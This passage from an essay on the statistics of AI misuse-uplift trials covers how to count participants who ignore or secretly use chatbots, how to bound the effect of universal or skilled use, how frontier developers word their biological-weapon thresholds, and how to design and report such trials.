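The complier average causal effect (CACE) leaves out people who ignore the AI, but who counts as a complier depends on the conditions of the study. A student who ignores a chatbot while earning an hourly wage might use it constantly for a personal goal. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers studying malicious actors have to recruit substitutes, such as students or professionals, whose motives and incentives differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

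The participants who most resemble a determined attacker may be the always-takers, who use AI even when the rules forbid it. The CACE leaves them out. In the contaminated version of the invented trial, the CACE was 16 points, while the effect on always-takers was 10. With different participants, the CACE could instead understate the effect on always-takers.

Researchers could check whether uplift varies with traits that attackers are likely to have, then give more weight to participants with those traits. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI access on participants' performance at growing cells varied with their earlier experience with biology (P = 0.27) or language models (P = 0.12). Neither result was significant, but a trial of 153 people would detect only large differences. A questionnaire given to volunteers also cannot measure how an intention to cause harm affects persistence.

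### What if everyone had used the AI?

A cautious developer might assume that every attacker would use the chatbot, and want to know the average effect if everyone used it. To calculate this from the invented trial, the developer would also need to know how often never-takers would succeed with the chatbot. The trial shows only that they succeed 10% of the time without it, because none of them used it.

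The economist Charles Manski handled such gaps by trying every value the missing number could have. Universal use would have produced only the 18 successes seen among users if all 40 never-takers in the AI arm would have failed with the chatbot, and 58 if all 40 would have succeeded. The control arm had 13 successes without AI, so the effect of universal use lies between 18 − 13 = 5 points and 58 − 13 = 45 points. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl later worked out the narrowest possible limits for trials with noncompliance, which for this trial are also 5 and 45 points.

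The range is 40 points wide because 40% of people are never-takers. Recruiting more participants would not narrow it, but raising take-up to 90% would reduce it to 10 points. Contamination widens the range, because researchers don't know how always-takers would have done without AI. With ten always-takers per arm, the range is −3 to 47 points, and the trial could no longer show that universal use would help at all. Allowing for chance in the original trial also widens its range, to roughly −5 to 57 points.

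Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions about the never-takers:

| Assumption | Never-takers' success rate with AI | Effect of universal use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 5 to 45 points |
| AI never turns a success into a failure | 10% to 100% | 9 to 45 points |
| In addition, never-takers would do no better with AI than compliers do | 10% to 30% | 9 to 17 points |
| AI doubles never-takers' success rate, as it does for compliers | 20% | 13 points |
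| Never-takers gain 15 points, as compliers do | 25% | 15 points |

The limits in the third row, 9 and 17 points, are the ITT and per-protocol estimates. Under those two assumptions, the effect of universal use must lie between these limits. Either assumption could fail, because bad advice from a chatbot can ruin an experiment that would otherwise have worked, and skilled people who see no need for a chatbot might do better with one than compliers do. The last two rows give exact answers, which differ because "the same effect" can mean the same ratio or the same number of points.

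Only two people in the AI arm of Hong and colleagues' trial never opened the chatbots, so the possible effects of universal use fall in a narrow range. The arm had four successes, and would have had six if both people had used the chatbots and then completed the core sequence. Leaving aside chance and the few control participants who used AI, the effect of universal use is between −1.4 and 1.2 percentage points. Universal use here means everyone using the chatbots at least once, with the same skill as these participants.

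### Using the AI well

The ITT, instrumental-variable and per-protocol estimators do not correct for unskilled use. Suppose everyone in the AI arm used the chatbot and 30% succeeded, while nobody in the control arm used it and 15% succeeded. All three estimates would be 15 percentage points. If skilled users would have succeeded 60% of the time, the effect of skilled use would be 45 points, but researchers could not learn this by reanalyzing who used the chatbot.

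Skilled use is a different treatment from the one that participants received. If nobody in the invented trial used the chatbot skilfully, researchers have no data on how skilled users would have done. Their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect of skilled use could be anything from −13 to 87 points. If using AI never makes participants less likely to succeed, and skilled use is at least as good as ordinary use, the lower limit rises to the ITT estimate of 9 points, but the upper limit stays at 87.

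It is also unclear what makes a user skilled. Part of the skill is prompting, such as uploading a photograph or asking the model to check its answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also lack the biology needed to recognise a wrong reply or think of the next question. Participants who took a prompting course would overcome the first weakness but still be novices in biology. A biology course would address the second, but it would also help participants who had no AI, so the trial would measure uplift in a better-trained population. A developer worried about attackers who learn for six months has to specify whether they learn prompting, biology or both.

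### How a 12-point threshold changes the decision

Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a model's uplift reaches 12 percentage points. The table shows how three possible rules apply to the invented trial.

| Analysis | Estimate (95% interval) | Act if the estimate is at least 12 | Act if it is also statistically significant | Act unless the trial rules out 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
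| ITT | 9 (−1.5 to 19.5) | No | No | Yes |
| Instrumental-variable | 15 (−2.4 to 32.4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Per-protocol | 17 (3.7 to 30.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle rule resembles Gupta and colleagues' test for material uplift. Under this rule, only the per-protocol estimate would trigger action, though it is the only estimate that is biased even when the usual assumptions hold. Under the last rule, the choice of analysis makes no difference because the trial is too small to rule out 12 points by any method.

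A larger trial would make the choice of analysis matter more. In the earlier example with 2,000 people in each arm, the ITT interval ended at 11.3 points. The instrumental-variable interval would run from about 11.1 to 18.9 points and the per-protocol interval from about 14.0 to 20.0. Under the last rule, the developer would act on the instrumental-variable and per-protocol results but not on the ITT result. The larger sample removes much of the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't settle whether the 12-point threshold refers to access to AI or use of it.

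The developer can resolve this by stating whether the threshold refers to the effect of access or the effect of use. At 60% take-up, a 12-point effect of use among compliers produces an access effect of 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points. Comparing the ITT estimate, which measures the effect of access, with a threshold meant for use would therefore make the threshold too hard to reach.

If the threshold concerns access for attackers, the developer could replace the volunteers' take-up with a guess about attackers' take-up. If 80% of attackers used the AI and those users gained the same 15 points as compliers, access would raise attackers' overall success by 12 points (0.8 × 15). The developer should act if it thinks nearly all attackers would use the chatbot, but not if it expects the same take-up as among the volunteers. The calculation makes this disputed assumption explicit, but it leaves out any gain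 from using the AI more skilfully than the volunteers did.

### How developers word their thresholds

The leading developers' published thresholds are less precise than 12 points, and they differ in whether they concern access, use or skilled use.

The first chemical and biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) covers AI systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This seems to describe the effect of using a model, because a model can be able to help even if many people ignore it. The wording doesn't specify how skilfully the people it helps use the model.

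A second threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic (2026) revised it in May to more closely match the threat it was worried about. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. This is skilled use by experts, so a trial of novices would provide little evidence about it. Anthropic's example of a world without the model includes the best AI of 2023, so a control participant who used a 2023 chatbot would be part of the baseline, although most trials would count that use as contamination.

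For protective measures, however, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their products or stolen model weights will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That likelihood depends on whether attackers would use the model and how much it would help them, so Anthropic's policy contains elements of both access and use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" biological and chemical threshold at meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, that enables novices to create known threats. Its "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI intends its evaluations to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get from the AI. It therefore tests with the strongest settings, almost no refusals and the best available supporting software, and it treats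 the result of any single test as a lower bound on the capability that may emerge later. Of the three developers, OpenAI commits most clearly to measuring skilled use. A trial in which novices use a chatbot however they like falls well short of that standard, even if the researchers correct for non-use.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet new legal requirements and said that the earlier one remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI has applied this reasoning to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities. Under such a rule, an inconclusive uplift trial is a reason for caution.

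Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many attackers would use the model, how much it would help them and how much damage they would do. The effect this threshold describes is closest to an effect of access, but among attackers, so a trial's ITT estimate would need adjusting for attackers' take-up and skill. In a note on a different risk, automated AI research, Google also warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do.

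| Threshold | Who gets the help | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with basic technical training | Use, with skill unspecified |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced expert teams | Skilled use |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Skilled use, given how OpenAI tests |
| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | Experts | Skilled use |
| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Access among attackers |

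None of these definitions specifies a number of percentage points or how to count people who ignore the model. Two developers could run the invented trial on the same model, get identical data and report different conclusions, each consistent with its own policy. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could still state before each trial which people the threshold concerns, how much and how well they would use the model, and what it will do if the trial is inconclusive.

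## Designing trials so that less depends on the analysis

Once a developer has decided whose use of the AI it cares about, it can try to get trial participants to use the AI in the same way. The choice of analysis hardly matters when nearly everyone follows their assignment. In the invented trial, 60% of the AI arm used the chatbot, and the ITT estimate was 9 percentage points, the instrumental-variable (IV) estimate 15 and the per-protocol estimate 17. If 95% had used it, and compliers and never-takers had succeeded at the same rates as before, the estimates would have been 14.3, 15 and 15.3.

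### How many more participants low take-up requires

High take-up also makes a trial cheaper. Because non-use and contamination dilute the ITT effect, the required sample grows roughly with

1 / (take-up in AI arm − take-up in control arm)².

The table applies this rule to the trial that Hong and colleagues planned. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completions from 18.8% to 40.4%, using a one-sided test. The last column treats that 21.6-point rise as the effect among compliers.

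| Difference in take-up | Sample needed, by the rule | People per arm in the planned trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 times | 75 |
| 90% | 1.2 times | 91 |
| 80% | 1.6 times | 112 |
| 60% | 2.8 times | 191 |
| 40% | 6.3 times | 406 |

The rule slightly overstates the increase in sample size here, because success rates closer to zero also vary less by chance. Use of the AI by the control group increases the required sample size as much as non-use in the treatment group. In the office-work trial by Cruces and colleagues, take-up was 84% in one arm and 13% in the other. With that difference of 71 percentage points, a trial needs about twice as many people as it would with full compliance. An IV analysis does not avoid this increase, because its confidence interval widens as the estimate grows.

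### Training both arms

The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to handle differences in AI skill, including an introductory course. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports separate interviews in which most experts thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should receive training or already know the tools. They also warned that a course for the AI arm alone might inadvertently teach some biology, which is a good reason to train everyone before randomization.

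Even brief training can raise take-up a lot. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave some law students optional access to a language model during an exam and gave others the same access plus about ten minutes of training. Usage was 26% without the training and 41% with it. If nothing else changed, a trial with 41% take-up would need only 40% as many people as one with 26%.

Training adds relatively little time to a long trial. Hong and colleagues' four-hour course was as long as one of their 39 laboratory sessions, so it added about 2.6% to each person's time. By the rule above, raising take-up from 80% to 81% would make up for the added time. The course used general examples instead of the study's tasks, and it covered images and how to deal with false answers. Participants still struggled to get correct advice, and Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training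 in future.

Training has two less obvious drawbacks. The trial no longer measures uplift for untrained users, which matters if the developer wants to know about them. Training may also tempt control participants to use AI when they aren't allowed to. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who had AI while learning a topic broke the rules more often on a later test without it. Learning about chatbots is a milder form of exposure, but researchers who train the control arm should probably also plan to block its access to them.

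### A practice period before randomization

Researchers could also let everyone practise with the AI for a few days and randomize only the people who used it. Drug researchers call this a run-in period. Unlike dropping non-users after randomization, it keeps the arms comparable, because the researchers decide who stays before assigning anyone to an arm.

If a practice period had removed every never-taker from the invented trial's population, the ITT effect would have been 15 points instead of 9. The researchers would have needed to randomize 236 people instead of 552 for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would have had to screen about 393 people to find those 236, but the other 157 would have left after a few days.

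Some people who try a chatbot in practice will not use it later. In the trial by Cruces and colleagues, 94% of the AI arm tried the chatbot in the tutorial and 84% used it on the task. Screening out the people who did not try it in the tutorial would have raised take-up to 89% at most. The practice task also has to be unrelated to the real one, or the control arm will carry the chatbot's advice into the trial. People assigned to the control arm may also resent losing a chatbot they have just got used to.

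The biggest drawback is that the result applies only to people who readily use the AI. That suits a threshold about determined attackers better than one about access for everyone. Researchers should publish the number of people they screened out, so that readers can calculate the effect of access. In the invented population, that effect would be 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, if the people screened out would have ignored the AI and gained nothing.

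### Easier interfaces and payment for results

The experts interviewed for STREAM said that people use an AI tool more when it is easy and enjoyable to use. They advise researchers to remove obstacles in the study environment and to test custom interfaces beforehand. Testing can show that a reasonable expectation about an interface was wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that volunteers found one version of ChatGPT distracting, although the Los Alamos researchers had expected it to suit untrained people better. That version also often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

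Interface features such as a task checklist or a timer on the chatbot's page can also help participants in the AI arm who ignore the AI (never-takers). If they do, the exclusion restriction fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI switched off.

Paying for results gives participants a reason to use whatever helps. STREAM's interviewees suggest fair hourly pay plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers of concern are often highly motivated. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. The payment should not depend on using the AI. Cruces and colleagues told participants that rewards depended only on their answers, not on whether they used the chatbot.

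Paskov and colleagues note that the same bonuses also tempt control participants to cheat. Suppose bonuses raise take-up in the AI arm from 60% to 80% but also raise it in the control arm from zero to 20%. The difference is still 60 points, so the trial needs as many people as before, and the researchers now have to measure contamination. Bonuses therefore work best where researchers can also block AI in the control arm.

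### Requiring people to use the AI

A rule that everyone in the AI arm must consult the chatbot would raise take-up further, but the trial would then measure the effect of compelled use, not what happens when people are free to ignore the AI. If the never-takers in the invented trial would gain only 5 points when forced to use the chatbot, and the compliers gain 15, the average effect would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The new trial would estimate this effect of universal use directly, whereas the original trial could only narrow it to between 5 and 45 points.

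Reluctant people might also satisfy the rule with one pointless question. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which pairs of people were supposed to use Microsoft's Copilot together. Of the 165 participants assigned to this protocol, 77 could not meet at the same time and 51 met but did not use Copilot jointly. Only 37 (22%) followed the protocol.

Some of STREAM's interviewees warned that participants might overuse AI and forget that they can also search the internet. Requiring AI use could make this worse. Someone who has to ask a chatbot at every step may perform less well than someone who asks when stuck. For most misuse trials, training, a good interface and payment for results seem preferable to a requirement, because participants still choose when the AI is worth using.

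### Keeping AI out of the control arm

The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and separate rooms or schedules for the two arms. Several said that researchers should also give participants incentives to follow the rules, instead of relying only on catching those who don't. Zhang and colleagues also took an easier precaution, giving each question set a code name to make cheating harder.

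Monitoring AI use is weaker than blocking it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), volunteers agreed to give up AI assistants for a set period, which was one day for the control group. A browser extension detected ChatGPT messages, and the researchers also asked participants whether they had used any AI assistant. Among people who finished the study, 19% of the treatment group and 8% of the control group broke the rule. These are probably underestimates, since the extension could not detect other chatbots.

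Blocking makes the comparison less realistic. A real novice without a chatbot could ask a stranger online for help, but Hong and colleagues' participants could not. Removing that option probably makes a chatbot look more useful than it is.

Blocks and monitoring on study devices also miss what people do at home, so a post-study amnesty is worth adding. After paying everyone, researchers should ask participants how often they used AI and for which tasks. They should keep those who admit using AI in the main analysis, because removing them can bias the result.

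An IV estimate needs only the share of control participants who used AI, so the survey could be anonymous. A secret ballot would probably be better than the list method described earlier, in which people report only how many statements are true of them. With 76 control participants split into two groups, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the list method's standard error would be about 23 percentage points. But if the survey is anonymous, researchers can't link admissions to results, which they would need to do for a per-protocol estimate or for success rates among compliers.

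### Measuring use before deciding what counts

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking use with tools such as activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings, and recording partial use on a continuous scale. This is good advice, because researchers can turn a detailed record into a yes-or-no measure later but can't do the reverse. A useful record would include the time of every message and the task it concerned. Researchers should also collect the same kind of data in both arms where they can.

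A trial with several outcomes needs records of chatbot use for each task. Suppose 97% of the AI arm used a chatbot at some point, but only 70% used it to assemble DNA. A 7-point ITT effect on that task then implies an effect of 7 / 0.7 = 10 points among compliers. Dividing by 0.97 would give 7.2 points, which is too low unless advice on other tasks also helped participants assemble DNA.

Before seeing any results, researchers should choose one main definition of use, preferably a low threshold such as asking one question relevant to the task. They can also report the IV estimate under two or three stricter definitions chosen in advance. The range of estimates shows how much the result depends on the definition, but it is not a confidence interval.

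*Principles and Guidelines* is right to put the intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis first in its guideline on compliance, since ITT needs the fewest assumptions. The guideline suggests the complier average causal effect (CACE) as a "sensitivity check", but a developer whose threshold concerns the effect of using the model should make the CACE a main result, with its own planned sample size.

The guideline's example definition, use of the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks, would work poorly in a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues set five tasks, so a participant who used a chatbot for four of them, exactly 80%, would count as a non-user. Participants also had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so if researchers counted only the tasks each person attempted, success would affect who counted as a user. If they applied the same rule to the control arm, secret AI use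 on three of the five tasks would not count as contamination.

The framework's advice on sample size also has a gap, because it does not mention take-up. It suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and a significance threshold of 0.005. At that threshold, a trial would need about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. If 0.3 is the effect of using the AI, and only 60% of the people given access use it, the trial would need more than 800 per arm. The framework acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

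Two of its other recommendations would help more than the 80% rule. Researchers should list non-adoption as a possible failure before the trial, along with how they would detect it, and they should monitor use during the trial. If take-up is only 40% after the first week, they could still send reminders, but they should write the rule for doing so in advance because an unplanned reminder changes the treatment.

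### Randomizing encouragement and coaching

Researchers can randomly choose some participants in the AI arm to receive extra encouragement, such as reminders or coaching, and compare them with the rest of the arm. Randomizing the encouragement avoids the selection problem that arises when keen participants choose to use the AI more.

The simplest version has three arms: no AI, AI, and AI with coaching. The table extends the invented trial on the assumption that coaching persuades half of the 40 never-takers to use the chatbot, and that using it raises their success rate from 10% to 20%.

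| | No AI | AI | AI with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate if coaching only persuades more people to use the AI | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| Success rate if coaching also makes the original users more skilled | 13% | 22% | 30% |

Random assignment alone identifies the effect of access without coaching (9 points), the effect of access with coaching (11 or 17 points), and the effect of adding coaching to access (2 or 8 points). These are all ITT effects, so researchers can estimate them without knowing who used the chatbot. A developer worried about attackers who will learn to use AI well could look mainly at the effect of access with coaching.

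Drawing further conclusions requires an assumption about how coaching works. If coaching only persuades more people to use the AI, dividing the 2-point gain by the 20-point rise in take-up gives 10 points, which is the true effect among the people it persuaded. If coaching also improves skill, so that the gain is 8 points, dividing by the same 20-point rise gives 40 points, four times the true effect. Researchers cannot tell from the three arms which assumption is right.

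In Chen and Bao's trial, which had these three arms, adding training to access raised exam results by 0.27 grade points (p = 0.027). Dividing by the 15-percentage-point rise in usage gives 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades, for each student whom training persuaded to use the model. That seems implausibly large. Training probably also helped students who would have used the model anyway, though chance may have inflated the difference. Access without training did not improve performance, so a trial without the trained arm could have led a reader to conclude that the model was no help.

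To separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of using it skillfully, researchers could randomly assign some participants to receive a plain reminder that it is available. A reminder contains no advice, so it is more likely than coaching to affect results only by increasing use. Coaching might also help people who have no AI, for example by making them plan their experiments. A fourth arm with coaching but no AI would measure this effect.

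The extra arms are expensive because each needs many participants. Detecting a difference between 22% and 30% would take about 470 people per arm, and between 22% and 24% about 6,900. A developer that can run only a small trial would do better to train everyone and use two arms. At Los Alamos, experts helped participants write prompts when they got stuck. A larger version of that trial could randomize who gets that help.

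### What to report

STREAM provisionally advises reporting the training, the participants' experience with AI, the models and safeguards, and the steps taken to prevent noncompliance. It does not specifically include take-up in each arm, which readers need for an IV estimate. Researchers can publish those figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Researchers should also report every count as a share of the people randomized. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that, among participants who finished, 81% of the treatment group and 92% of the control group complied fully. But 26% of the control group didn't finish, compared with 14% of the treatment group. Out of everyone randomized, confirmed full compliance was about 70% in the treatment group and 68% in the control group.

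The template below uses the contaminated version of the invented trial, with ten always-takers in each arm.

| Number to report | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| People randomized | 100 | 100 |
| People with no recorded outcome | 0 | 0 |
| People whose use of AI is unknown | 0 | 0 |
| People who used AI, under the main definition | 60 | 10 |
| Successes among users | 18 | 3 |
| Successes among non-users | 4 | 11 |

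Beside the table, researchers should state the definition of use, when they chose it and how they measured use in each arm. They should repeat the last three rows for any other definition. If the outcome is a score, they should replace the success counts with averages and standard deviations. A reader can then calculate all three estimates:

- **Intention-to-treat:** 22/100 − 14/100 = 8 points.
- **Instrumental-variable:** 8 points / (60/100 − 10/100) = 16 points.
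- **Per-protocol:** 18/60 − 11/90 = 17.8 points.
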